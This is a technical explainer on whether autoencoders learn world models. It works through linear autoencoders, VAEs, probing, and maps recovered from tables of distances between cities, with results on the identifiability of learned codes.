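# Whether autoencoders learn world models

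## What an autoencoder does and what is meant by a world model

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. To keep the network from simply copying, the designer makes it compress the input into a short list of numbers and rebuild the whole input from that list. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, group similar items and spot anomalies. A world model is, roughly, a learned internal model of an environment, which may resemble a map of a city or a simulator of a game. An autoencoder might learn such a model when its inputs come from an environment. For example, if a few numbers are enough to redraw a picture of a room, they may also encode where the furniture is.

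*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) traces the autoencoder to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986, while *Representation Learning* (2012) credits work by LeCun in 1987, Bourlard and Kamp in 1988, and Hinton and Zemel in 1994.

### Encoder, decoder and code

The network has two parts. The encoder, e, turns an input x into a list of numbers z = e(x), which the literature calls the code, the latent or the latent representation. The decoder, d, turns the code back into something of the same size as x. Training adjusts both parts together to shrink the reconstruction loss, most often the squared difference between input and output, averaged over the data:

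loss = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

Nobody has to label anything, because the input serves as its own correct answer.

Suppose a camera looks down on an empty corridor where a trolley rolls back and forth. Each picture has 64 by 64 grey pixels, or 4,096 numbers. Only the trolley's position differs between pictures, so a code of a single number is enough to redraw any of them. To redraw them well, the network must give different codes to positions that look different. It is trained only on the pixels and is never given the trolley's position. If the code still tracks the trolley, the network has learned a fact about the corridor by compressing pictures of it.

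The bottleneck is the limit on the size or information content of the code. Without one, the encoder and decoder can both pass their input through unchanged and reach a loss of zero. However, Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) point out in *Autoencoders* that even a code of one number permits overfitting if the encoder and decoder have enough capacity to give every training sample an index. With 1,000 corridor pictures, the encoder could assign them the codes 0.001, 0.002 and so on in any order, and the decoder could memorise which picture belongs to which number. The loss on those pictures would be tiny, but the codes would be useless as a description of the corridor. The decoder would usually reconstruct new pictures badly because it has no entry for them, so a low loss on the training data alone is weak evidence that the code is useful.

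Designers have other ways to stop the network from copying. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to produce the clean version. A contractive autoencoder is penalized for how much its code changes when the input changes slightly. A sparse autoencoder may have a long code, but a penalty keeps most of its entries near zero for any one input. Interpretability researchers also use sparse autoencoders, but they train them on a language model's internal activations rather than on observations of an environment. Their results concern what the language model computes, which is a separate subject from whether an autoencoder captures the environment behind its own data.

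### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder gives each input one fixed code, and the designer has little control over where the codes fall. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a probability distribution. For each entry of the code, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The VAE then draws a random value for that entry from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the resulting code z.

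The loss has two parts. One is the familiar reconstruction error. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and here it measures how far the code's distribution departs from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In the form that Bank and colleagues give, with the symbols adapted:

loss = c‖x − d(z)‖² + KL( N(μ(x), σ(x)²), N(0, 1) )

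The constant c sets the relative weight of the two parts. Kingma and Welling derive an exact formula for the KL term when the distributions are bell curves. Each entry of the code adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing, but it also carries no information about the input. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, which specifies the input much more precisely, adds about 3.8. The KL term therefore acts as a bottleneck on information, whatever the length of the code.

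Because the code is drawn at random, the decoder often receives a number slightly off the mean. If neighbouring codes belonged to very different pictures, as with the arbitrary index, each small displacement would produce the wrong picture and a large reconstruction error. Training with this noise therefore tends to place similar inputs close together in the code. But the similarity is pixel by pixel, and two places in a building can look alike while being far apart. The KL term can also cause the code to omit real features of the environment. If a small ball covers only three or four pixels, encoding its position may increase the KL term by more than it reduces the reconstruction error, in which case the total loss is lowest when the code omits the ball.

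A VAE can also generate new data by running the decoder on a code drawn from the standard bell curve. Chen (2026) explains in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that a plain autoencoder offers no principled way to generate data, because it assigns no probabilities to codes. The VAE's output may be a plausible new picture of a corridor, but it is only a single picture, and the decoder has no part that predicts how the trolley will move.

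### The environment and three questions about a code

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses terms from control theory to describe the environment that produces the data. The simplified version here omits random noise. The environment has a state s, the variables that fully describe it at one moment. An agent or a camera receives an observation x = g(s), which may show only part of the state. When the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state f(s, a). The rule f is called the dynamics.

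In the corridor, the state is the trolley's position and velocity, the observation is the picture, and the action might be a push. One sharp picture shows where the trolley is but not how fast it is rolling, so a trolley at rest and one moving through the same spot give the encoder the same input. Training cannot put velocity into the code of a single picture, because g has already discarded it. An encoder that reads several pictures in a row can work out the velocity from the change in position between them. Zhu therefore warns against confusing the code with the state. The state belongs to the environment, while a network computes the code from observations, and the two need not match one to one.

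With these terms one can ask three things of any code.

1. Does it contain the state? In symbols, is there some function that recovers s, or the part of s one cares about, from e(g(s))?
2. Is it arranged like the environment? Do places that are close together get codes that are close together, and do distances between codes follow distances in the environment?
3. Can anything in the system compute what happens next, given the present code and an action?

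A code can do well on one of these and badly on another. The arbitrary index for the corridor pictures contains the position, in that each number belongs to exactly one picture, but the order of the numbers is unrelated to the order of places along the corridor.

The arrangement can also go wrong in milder ways, as Chen shows with the simplest case, an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear, which means they only multiply by fixed weights and add. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the flat surface closest to the data and describes each point by coordinates along perpendicular axes on that surface. A linear autoencoder at its lowest squared loss finds the same surface, but its axes can be any set that spans the surface, perpendicular or not. Bank and colleagues write that such a network achieves the same latent representation as PCA, but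 this is too strong, because the surface is the same while the coordinates can differ.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly even when its code is a distorted map. Suppose the trolley can move anywhere on the floor of a hall, and its position is p metres along the hall and q metres across. If the encoder outputs (p + q, q), a decoder can subtract the second number from the first to recover p and redraw the picture perfectly. But a step of one metre along the hall moves the code by 1, while a step of one metre across moves it by about 1.41. The code slants the floor plan, and the reconstruction loss does not penalize this. Nonlinear encoders and decoders can fit far richer data because they allow the data surface to curve, but their codes can stretch and bend the floor plan as well as slant it.

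The reconstruction loss is a sum over single observations, each compared only with its own reconstruction, so shuffling the frames of a film doesn't change it. Training an autoencoder on one frame at a time therefore doesn't reward it for learning that a rolling trolley keeps rolling. Zhu makes the general point that a latent representation does not by itself specify how the environment evolves. That requires a latent dynamics model, a separate component that takes the current code and an action and predicts the next code.

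Prediction alone doesn't guarantee a good code either. Zhu describes an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input. A dynamics model can then predict the next code perfectly, but the code contains no information about the environment. Reconstruction guards against this failure, because a decoder can't reproduce different pictures from one constant. This is a fair argument for keeping a decoder in a system whose purpose is prediction.

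### Reading a code with a probe

The numbers in a code aren't labeled. To find out whether a code holds the trolley's position, researchers freeze the encoder, collect codes for pictures in which they know the position, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the position from the code. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the code by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant.

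The usual score is R², the share of a variable's variation that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose the trolley stands in turn at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and the probe predicts 1.2, 1.9, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.0. The squared errors add up to 0.10. The mean position is 3 metres, and the squared deviations from it add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 0.10/10 = 0.99. A probe that predicted 3 metres every time would score 0, and one with a larger total squared error would score below 0.

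A high score may be due more to the probe than to the code. For example, the encoder might give the five positions, in order, the codes 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The best linear probe on this code reaches an R² of only 0.09, but a probe with enough capacity to memorise a table (code 3 means 1 metre, code 5 means 2 metres, and so on) reaches 1. The table is stored in the probe, which learned it from positions the researchers supplied. Testing the probe on new pictures of the same five positions would not reveal the problem, because the same table still works. The problem is even clearer with an "encoder" that passes on the raw pixels. A deep network can learn to locate a trolley in an image, so it would score very well as a probe on this code, although the encoder did nothing to extract the position.

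A high probe score is therefore evidence that the code contains a variable, but little evidence that the variable is in a usable form. A linear probe comes closer to testing the arrangement, because it can only tilt, stretch and shift the code. Yet on the slanted floor plan, a linear probe for p and q would score a perfect 1 even though the distances in the code are wrong. Checking whether a network has learned a map with correct distances requires comparing the distances directly. Running the same probe on the raw input or on the code of an untrained network also helps, because it shows how well the probe scores without the learned code.

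### How one term came to cover both a map and a simulator

The older of the two meanings is the simulator. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers built such models by hand. The late-1960s program SHRDLU, for example, answered questions about tabletop objects by consulting a simple world of blocks. Handmade models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

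The idea returned in 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "world model" to machine learning. He used it for recurrent networks (networks that carry information from one time step to the next) that predict what will happen and so help to train an agent. The term became more widely used in 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent that combined a VAE with a predictor of future codes. In this line of work, a world model has to predict the effects of actions, as Craik's did.

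The idea of a world model as a map became prominent with large language models. When these systems turned out to be able to play the board game Othello from text, some researchers looked inside them for a representation of the board. They wanted a readable description of the present state, which a network could have without separate machinery for simulating the future. Quanta Magazine is sceptical that such searches have found a coherent model, and describes the results so far as disconnected rules of thumb.

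Current usage includes both meanings. Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and gives it a broad definition: a system has a world model if it has learned to represent at least part of the "structure, state, or dynamics" of its environment in a way that helps it understand, predict or decide. This definition covers both a code from which one can read a trolley's position and a system that predicts where the trolley will be after a push. An autoencoder alone could qualify only in the map sense, and researchers disagree about how accurate or complete the map must be.

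## What an autoencoder can recover from a table of distances between cities

The example of the hall showed that a slanted floor plan can pass through an autoencoder without any loss. A table of distances between cities is useful for working out how far such distortion can go, because the calculation is short and anyone can check the answer against the true map. Here a world model would be a map, so the test is whether the code for each city gives its position. Researchers have trained other kinds of network on distances between cities, but there seems to be no published experiment with an autoencoder, so the four-city example below is a calculation. It gives the best result a network could reach, which an actual training run might not achieve.

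### Turning distances into a map

Multidimensional scaling is a statistical method that places objects, such as cities, in space so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) credits the idea to Torgerson in 1952. The simplest version, classical scaling, uses only algebra, without trial and error. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (Adams, Blumstein and Kassab, 2019) sets out the steps, which are short enough to do by hand for four cities.

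Let cities A, B, C and D stand at the corners of a rectangle 4 units long and 3 wide. AB and CD are the long sides, BC and AD are the short sides, and both diagonals measure 5. The first step is to square every distance.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 9 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

The second step, double-centring, removes the averages and multiplies by −½:

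new entry = −½ × (squared distance − row mean − column mean + overall mean)

Here the row means, the column means and the overall mean are all 12.5, so each entry becomes −½ × (squared distance − 12.5).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 | −1.75 | −6.25 | 1.75 |
| B | −1.75 | 6.25 | 1.75 | −6.25 |
| C | −6.25 | 1.75 | 6.25 | −1.75 |
| D | 1.75 | −6.25 | −1.75 | 6.25 |

If we measure positions from the centre of the rectangle, with p along its length and q across it, each entry in the double-centred table is the product of the two cities' p values plus the product of their q values. A is at (−2, −1.5) and B is at (2, −1.5), so their entry is (−2 × 2) + (−1.5 × −1.5) = −4 + 2.25 = −1.75. Double-centring thus turns the distances into sums of products, which are easier to separate into one part for each direction.

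The third step finds the eigenvectors of the new table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the table, gives the same list scaled by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Here (−½, ½, ½, −½) has eigenvalue 16 and (−½, −½, ½, ½) has eigenvalue 9. The other two eigenvalues are 0, so two numbers per city are enough to reproduce the distances.

The last step multiplies each list by the square root of its eigenvalue. The square root is 4 for the first list and 3 for the second, so the lists become (−2, 2, 2, −2) and (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Reading them city by city gives A = (−2, −1.5), B = (2, −1.5), C = (2, 1.5) and D = (−2, 1.5). These points form the original rectangle, although the calculation used no coordinates as input.

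The method works for any number of cities and any number of dimensions. Adams and colleagues cite a theorem that a table has an exact map in ordinary space if and only if double-centring leaves no negative eigenvalue. The map is then unique apart from shifts, rotations and reflections. *Generative inpainting of incomplete Euclidean distance matrices of trajectories* (2024) lists the conditions for recovering the points: the table must be complete, free of noise and labelled to show which pair each distance belongs to.

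### The linear autoencoder and its stretched map

Now suppose a linear autoencoder receives the double-centred table. Each city is one training example, its input is its row of four numbers, and the code has two entries. A linear decoder rebuilds a row by adding up two fixed lists of numbers, each multiplied by one entry of the code, so its outputs all lie on one plane in the four-dimensional space of possible rows. The best reconstruction of a row is the nearest point on that plane. The loss is therefore lowest when the plane is the one closest to the rows, which is the plane that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. For the four cities, the two eigenvectors span this plane, and all four rows lie exactly in it, so the loss is zero.

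Bourlard and Kamp (1988) analysed such networks in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, whose title uses an older name for autoencoding. *Autoencoders reloaded* restates their result that an autoencoder with a single hidden layer can at best perform a singular value decomposition, the matrix calculation behind PCA, even if the hidden units are nonlinear. This is because, with a linear decoder, even a nonlinear encoder can only pick points on a plane, and a linear encoder already reaches the nearest ones. Baldi adds that the loss of a linear autoencoder has no local minima, so training can't settle permanently on a wrong plane, although it may slow down near saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at its lowest value.

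The plane is right, but the positions on it are not yet a map. To get A's coordinates along the two principal axes, one multiplies its row by each eigenvector, entry by entry, and adds up:

first: 6.25 × (−½) + (−1.75) × ½ + (−6.25) × ½ + 1.75 × (−½) = −8

second: 6.25 × (−½) + (−1.75) × (−½) + (−6.25) × ½ + 1.75 × ½ = −4.5

The four cities come out at (±8, ±4.5) instead of (±2, ±1.5). The long direction has grown by a factor of 4 and the short one by a factor of 3, because PCA on the rows multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, while classical scaling multiplies it by the eigenvalue's square root. Shrinking the code until the long side is 4 again leaves the short side at 2.25 instead of 3, so B appears closer to C than it is.

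Even this version is not the only one that minimises the loss. An encoder could divide the first entry by 4 and the second by 3, which gives the true map, and a decoder that multiplied them back would still reach zero loss. The encoder could also slant the map like the floor plan of the hall. Any invertible linear change to the code leaves the loss unchanged, because the decoder can undo it with another linear step. Baldi therefore calls the best solution unique only "up to equivalence".

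That freedom still leaves much of the geography intact. Straight lines stay straight, parallel roads stay parallel, and a town halfway between two others stays halfway. But right angles may not stay right angles, and one can no longer compare lengths in different directions.

With a one-entry code, the network would keep the direction with eigenvalue 16 and lose the other. A and D would both have the code −8, and B and C would both have 8, so the map would collapse onto a line. The total squared loss would be 4 × 4.5² = 81. Classical scaling with one coordinate has the same error, measured as Adams and colleagues do, by comparing the double-centred table with the one computed from the map. For a table with an exact map, the two methods keep the same directions and differ only in how they scale them.

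Double-centring the table applies knowledge of geometry before the autoencoder is trained. The rectangle doesn't need this step because its corners are equally far from the centre. Subtracting the column means from the raw squared distances therefore gives the double-centred table times −2, and a linear autoencoder with an adjustable offset would find the same plane from the raw squared distances. For cities scattered across a country, a row of squared distances depends on p, q and p² + q². A linear autoencoder would then need three entries in its code to reconstruct the rows exactly, although p and q determine p² + q². Dokmanić and colleagues prove that a table of squared distances between points in d dimensions has at most d + 2 independent rows, however many points there are.

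### Tables that fit no map exactly

Real tables of distances rarely match a flat map exactly. The road distances between ten US cities don't, but Adams and colleagues apply classical scaling to them and obtain a two-dimensional map whose straight-line distances approximate the road distances. Dokmanić and colleagues use train times between five Swiss cities, rotate and scale the result to line up with the real map, and call the fit "remarkably good".

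No map could match all the travel times in the table. The direct journey from Geneva to Zürich takes 158 minutes, but the times from Geneva to Neuchâtel and from Neuchâtel to Zürich add up to only 152. Double-centring the table gives one eigenvalue of about 15,100, a second of about 400, and two negative ones of a few hundred each, which reflect these inconsistencies. The five cities lie almost on a line from Geneva to Zürich, and the times are more than enough to recover their order and rough spacing, so the Swiss map is good evidence for that dimension. It is weak evidence for the second dimension, because the cities' positions to either side of the line depend on an eigenvalue hardly larger in size than the negative ones.

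A linear autoencoder could do worse than classical scaling on a table like this. Classical scaling discards negative eigenvalues because they correspond to no real coordinate. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss depends on the squares of the eigenvalues, so its code keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, whether positive or negative. If the contradictions in a table were large enough, one entry of the code would represent them instead of the map.

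### Ordinary distances and a nonlinear code

Most tables list plain distances, not squared ones. For the rectangle, A's row would be (0, 4, 5, 3). Subtracting the column means from this table leaves three directions, with eigenvalues of −6, −4 and −2. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code would lose the direction with eigenvalue −2, which accounts for 4 of the 56 units of squared variation (36 + 16 + 4), or about 7%. Plain distances between different points have no limit like d + 2, so each new city adds another direction, and a linear code has to grow with the table to stay exact.

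A nonlinear autoencoder can do it with two numbers, because a place's distances to three cities determine where it is, provided the three are not on one line. Put A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and D at (0, 3), and write a, b and d for a place's distances to them. Subtracting the squared distances from one another removes the squares of the unknown coordinates, which leaves

p = (a² − b² + 16) / 8

q = (a² − d² + 9) / 6

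City C has a = 5, b = 3 and d = 4, so p = (25 − 9 + 16)/8 = 4 and q = (25 − 16 + 9)/6 = 3, which is its true position. Two distances would leave two possible positions, mirror images of each other across the line through the two cities. The distance to a third city on the same line would not distinguish them.

An encoder that can approximate squares can compute these formulas. The decoder then uses Pythagoras's theorem to compute the distance to every city in the table, so its weights must contain those cities' positions. Such a network contains the map twice, in the codes and in the decoder's weights.

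This proves that a two-number code can contain the map, but training may find a different code. The encoder could output (p³, q) and the decoder could start by taking the cube root of p³, without increasing the loss. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) points out that, for any kind of data, reconstruction leaves the geometry of the code unconstrained in this way. *Triplet-Based Wireless Channel Charting* (2020) notes the same problem in channel charting, in which engineers try to map the positions of phones from radio measurements. A designer can add a term to the loss that compares distances in the code with distances in the input. For a table of cities, however, this would amount to multidimensional scaling with a network attached, and the correct map would be due to the added term.

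The network could also memorise the four rows, as with the arbitrarily numbered corridor pictures, but testing it on a fifth city would reveal this. A city at the centre of the rectangle is 2.5 units from every corner. The formulas place it at (2, 1.5), from which the decoder calculates all four distances correctly, whereas a network that had memorised the rows would get them right only by luck.

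### How much a map saves

With four cities, an autoencoder gains little from learning geometry. The table has six distances. A map needs eight coordinates, but three are arbitrary because the map can slide in two directions and rotate, so learning the map only reduces six numbers to five.

The saving from storing a map instead of a table of distances grows quickly with the number of cities. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses 5,075 cities on a flat projection of the world to train transformers, the type of network behind language models. These cities have 5,075 × 5,074 / 2 = 12,875,275 pairwise distances. A flat map of them needs 2 × 5,075 − 3 = 10,147 numbers, or about one for every 1,269 distances.

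The best argument for expecting compression to produce a map is that any short description that reproduces nearly 13 million distances has to exploit the fact that they come from points on a plane. But the description includes the decoder as well as the codes, so short codes alone do not guarantee a map. If each city's code were an arbitrary serial number, the codes would be even shorter than coordinates, and the decoder would have to store the table itself. A decoder with some tens of thousands of adjustable weights has no room for that, whereas one with many millions might. An experiment on such a table would therefore need to limit the size of both the decoder and the code, or test the network on cities it had not seen.

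### Cities on a globe

Park's flat projection avoids a problem that arises when the distances follow the curved surface of the Earth. A ring road has the same problem in one dimension. Suppose the cities stand along the ring and the table gives distances along the road. One angle describes each place, but if the code is a single number that varies continuously around the ring, some pair of opposite places must share the same code. To see why, consider the difference between the code of a place and the code of the place exactly opposite. Moving half a turn around the ring swaps the two places, which reverses the sign of the difference, so the difference must be zero somewhere along the way.

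This extends to the globe by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which says that any continuous code of two numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same code. The simplest example is to record only the two horizontal coordinates seen from above the North Pole, so that both poles get the code (0, 0). The decoder then has to produce the same row of distances for both poles. Opposite points are about 20,000 km apart, so a city 3,000 km from one is about 17,000 km from the other. The best compromise under squared error is 10,000 km, which is wrong by 7,000 km in both cases.

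Latitude and longitude don't contradict the theorem, because it applies only to continuous codes and longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Two neighbouring islands there can have codes at opposite edges of the map. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate the jump with a very steep change. The theorem is also less restrictive when an autoencoder trains on a finite list of cities, because the places that share a code may lie in the ocean, where the table has no entry. A two-number code could therefore reconstruct a table of real cities quite well, and the fault would appear only when someone tested it on places in between.

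Three numbers avoid the problem, because they can be a city's coordinates in ordinary space, measured from the centre of the Earth, which vary smoothly everywhere. The decoder calculates the straight-line distance through the Earth and converts it to a distance over the surface. Classical scaling can also recover the globe, but only if one first converts the surface distances to straight-line distances. Otherwise it keeps adding coordinates. For evenly spaced points on a circle, Adams and colleagues show that as the number of points grows, the coordinates approach (cos θ, sin θ), then a third of (cos 3θ, sin 3θ), then a fifth of (cos 5θ, sin 5θ), and so on without end. The first pair, which is the circle itself, accounts for about 81% of the sum of the positive eigenvalues.

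Curvature can be hard to detect in a table that covers only part of the globe. The blog post *tensorflow earth radius* (2017) fits a flat Earth and then a curved one to the six distances between Munich, Bahrain, Vladivostok and Astana. The flat map has five unknowns, and no values for them match all six distances. The curved model adds the Earth's radius as a sixth unknown. Double-centring the same distances gives eigenvalues of about 39.3, 8.0, 0.25 and 0, in millions of square kilometres. The third would be zero on a flat Earth, and here it is only about half a percent of the total, even though Munich and Vladivostok are more than 8,000 km apart. An autoencoder with a two-number code would have a small reconstruction error on this table, and the error would give little hint that the Earth is round.

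The number of coordinates also matters when reading a map out of a trained network. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) trained linear probes on a language model's internal activations to predict three coordinates for each landmark instead of latitude and longitude. The average error was 535 miles, measured through the Earth. The same choice would arise with an autoencoder. A linear probe for latitude and longitude could score poorly on a code that contained a perfect globe, because neither latitude nor longitude is a linear function of the three coordinates.

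### A network that sees only city labels

All of these results depend on giving the autoencoder distances, and they change if its input is only a label for each city. A label is usually a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). Each label differs from every other by the same amount. Subtracting the column means leaves eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 0, where the distances gave 16, 9, 0 and 0. Because the three nonzero eigenvalues are equal, a linear autoencoder with a two-number code reaches the same loss with any plane in those three dimensions.

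A nonlinear autoencoder may reproduce every label perfectly without learning any geography. Swapping the labels of two cities changes nothing in the training data, so training cannot favour a code that puts neighbours together, and any resemblance between the code and a map would be a coincidence.

In *Emergence of Global Structure from Local Associations*, Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro kept the labels as input but changed the target output. The places formed a small square grid, and for each one the network had to output the place itself and its immediate neighbours, using a hidden layer of only two units. This is no longer a true autoencoder, since the target differs from the input, but the narrow layer still serves as the code. The inputs again had no structure, so the network could learn about the layout only from the lists of neighbours.

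The two units often formed a recognisable map. On a three-by-three grid of places, one run aligned its axes with the rows and columns, while another turned the grid by 45 degrees. In some runs the grid lines crossed, even though training had converged. The network could identify every place's neighbours correctly even when the overall layout was wrong. Adding noise to the hidden units helped to untangle the maps. With 25 places, it also helped to train first on nine landmarks, then hold their positions fixed while the network learned the rest.

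In another paper, Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro then asked whether the order of experience could replace a list of neighbours. They trained networks to predict sequences of objects, reasoning that objects met one after another usually stand close together. The networks received no direct spatial information, but distances between their internal representations correlated with distances in the layout. In both papers, the geography came from what the network had to predict. A full row of distances supplies much more geographic information than a list of neighbours, because it relates each city to every other city, not only its neighbours.

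### What no distance table contains

Even with a complete table, a perfectly trained network cannot recover which way is north or where on Earth the cities are, because turning the rectangle by 30 degrees or moving it to another continent leaves all six distances the same. It also cannot recover whether a traveller going round the rectangle from A to B to C turns left or right at B, because a mirror image has the same distances. Removing these ambiguities on a flat map requires the true coordinates of three cities that are not on one line. The coordinates of two cities would fix the position and rotation but still allow the mirror image.

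Straight-line distances also contain nothing about roads. A and B are 4 units apart whether a motorway joins them or a mountain range separates them. A table of road distances or train times would contain some of this, but only as totals. You can't tell from the total alone whether the 158 minutes from Geneva to Zürich are due to a long route, a slow train or a wait at a station.

The table also doesn't record what happens when someone travels. It contains no actions and no states before and after them, so the network has no examples to learn the dynamics from. A designer could add a rule of movement by hand, and the form of the code would determine how simple the rule could be. On the true map, driving one unit along the rectangle adds 1 to the first coordinate. In the stretched code (±8, ±4.5), it adds 4, and driving one unit across adds 3 to the second coordinate. These amounts are the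 same wherever the journey starts, so the stretched map would work nearly as well as the true one. In the code (p³, q), with p measured from A, the amount added to the first entry depends on position. The first unit of the journey from A to B adds 1, and the last adds 37.

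## What the mathematics of reconstruction guarantees and leaves open

The stretched and slanted maps of the four cities are examples of a freedom that every autoencoder has. Take a trained encoder e and decoder d, and let φ be any invertible map from codes to codes, which means that another map, φ⁻¹, undoes it. Now build a second autoencoder that applies φ after the encoder and φ⁻¹ before the decoder. For every input x, its output is

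d(φ⁻¹(φ(e(x)))) = d(e(x))

This is also the output of the first autoencoder, so the reconstruction loss is the same.

The cubed coordinate in the cities example was one such warp. In a corridor 10 metres long, the trolley's position p and the code p³/100 both run from 0 to 10, but the code rises by only 0.01 over the first metre and by 2.71 over the last. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) analyse the problem formally in *Properties from Mechanisms* and conclude that perfect reconstruction leaves a standard autoencoder's encoder "essentially unconstrained".

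An autoencoder that reconstructs every picture perfectly must give different pictures different codes. If two equally common pictures shared a code, the decoder could do no better than output their average, which would miss each picture by half the distance between them, so the loss would not be zero. The code therefore keeps everything the pictures show about the state, and a flexible enough probe could read it. Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee anything about the distances between codes or the axes of the code space.

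One response is to measure distances through the decoder instead of in the code itself. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) accept that codes are arbitrary, but prove that the data can still determine meaningful distances, angles and volumes, under mild conditions and without labels. For example, one can measure the distance between two codes by moving gradually from one to the other, decoding each step and adding up the changes in the picture. Warping the code does not alter the total, because the φ⁻¹ in the decoder cancels the warp. But the total measures change in the picture, which may not be proportional to physical distance in the corridor.

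### How far a real network narrows the choice

The warping argument assumes that the network can also compute φ and φ⁻¹, which a restricted network may not be able to do. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example from earlier work, in which the decoder is a polynomial of the same degree as the true rule from state to observation. If such an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, its code equals the state up to a linear change and a shift, so the code may still mix the state's variables. With a true rule of degree 2, for example, a code equal to the cube root of the state would need a decoder of degree 6, and a code equal to the cube of the state would need a decoder that takes roots. The designer has to know the right degree, however, and pictures of solid objects do not follow a polynomial, since a pixel changes abruptly when an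 edge passes over it.

*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) covers VAEs for black-and-white data in which the decoder computes each pixel's probability of being white from a single weighted sum of the code's entries. If two such models fit the data equally well, their decoders differ only by a rotation of the code and an error that vanishes as the number of pixels grows. This holds even if the models also learn the distribution of the codes. But the decoder is too simple for most pictures. With a one-number code and the usual S-shaped function, a pixel's probability of being white can only rise or only fall along the corridor, whereas a real pixel turns white when the trolley arrives and black again after it leaves.

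A milder restriction applies to deep networks. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) consider decoders that stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is 0, the decoder preserves small distances exactly. When two training runs produce the same reconstructions, each code in the first run can be mapped to its reconstruction and from there to the matching code in the second run. Neither step changes small distances, so the two sets of codes can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. For larger L, the disagreement that remains after the best such alignment is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 1.73 for L = 1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as L rises from 0.

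Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of autoencoders trained on handwritten digits from different random starting weights. They varied the bend in the networks' activation function, which limits how much each layer of the decoder can distort distances. The less the decoders distorted distances, the better the two codes in a pair matched after alignment. They name the difficulty of measuring this distortion in ordinary networks as their main limitation, but argue that common training techniques, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), push networks towards low distortion.

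Two runs can learn matching codes that both misrepresent the environment. To guarantee a correct map, Nelson and colleagues also have to assume that the environment's rule from state to picture nearly preserves distances. A white square sliding across a black picture satisfies this, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The assumption fails if the squares also vary in size, because a step by a large square changes more pixels than a step by a small one. It also fails for a camera at one end of the corridor, because the trolley looks larger when it is near. A decoder that preserved distances between pictures would give the near end of the corridor too much room in the code in every run.

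### Separating the factors

A rotated map is still a good map, but many researchers want a disentangled code, in which each entry corresponds to one factor, such as the trolley's position or the brightness of the lights. An engineer could then read the position from a single entry, and changing the lighting would not affect that entry.

VAE training pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve, or Gaussian. For a code with two entries, z₁ and z₂, the height of this curve depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so it is the same in every direction. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that one can therefore rotate every code, say by 45 degrees, and have the decoder begin by rotating it back, and the model will still generate the same pictures with the same probabilities. If the entries were position and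 brightness before the rotation, each is now a mixture of both.

A VAE's actual training loss can change when the code is rotated, because the encoder must set the random spread of each entry separately. Suppose the pictures determine position to within 0.1 and brightness to within 0.5. In the rotated code, the uncertainty forms a slanted ellipse, which separate spreads cannot describe, and the best approximation raises the loss by about 0.96 per picture. The original axes therefore give a lower loss, but only when the pictures determine the factors with unequal precision. If both spreads were 0.1, the uncertainty would be a circle and the rotation would not change the loss.

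The Gaussian does not fix distances either. Rotating each code about the centre by an angle that increases with its distance from the centre leaves the distribution unchanged but turns straight corridors into spirals.

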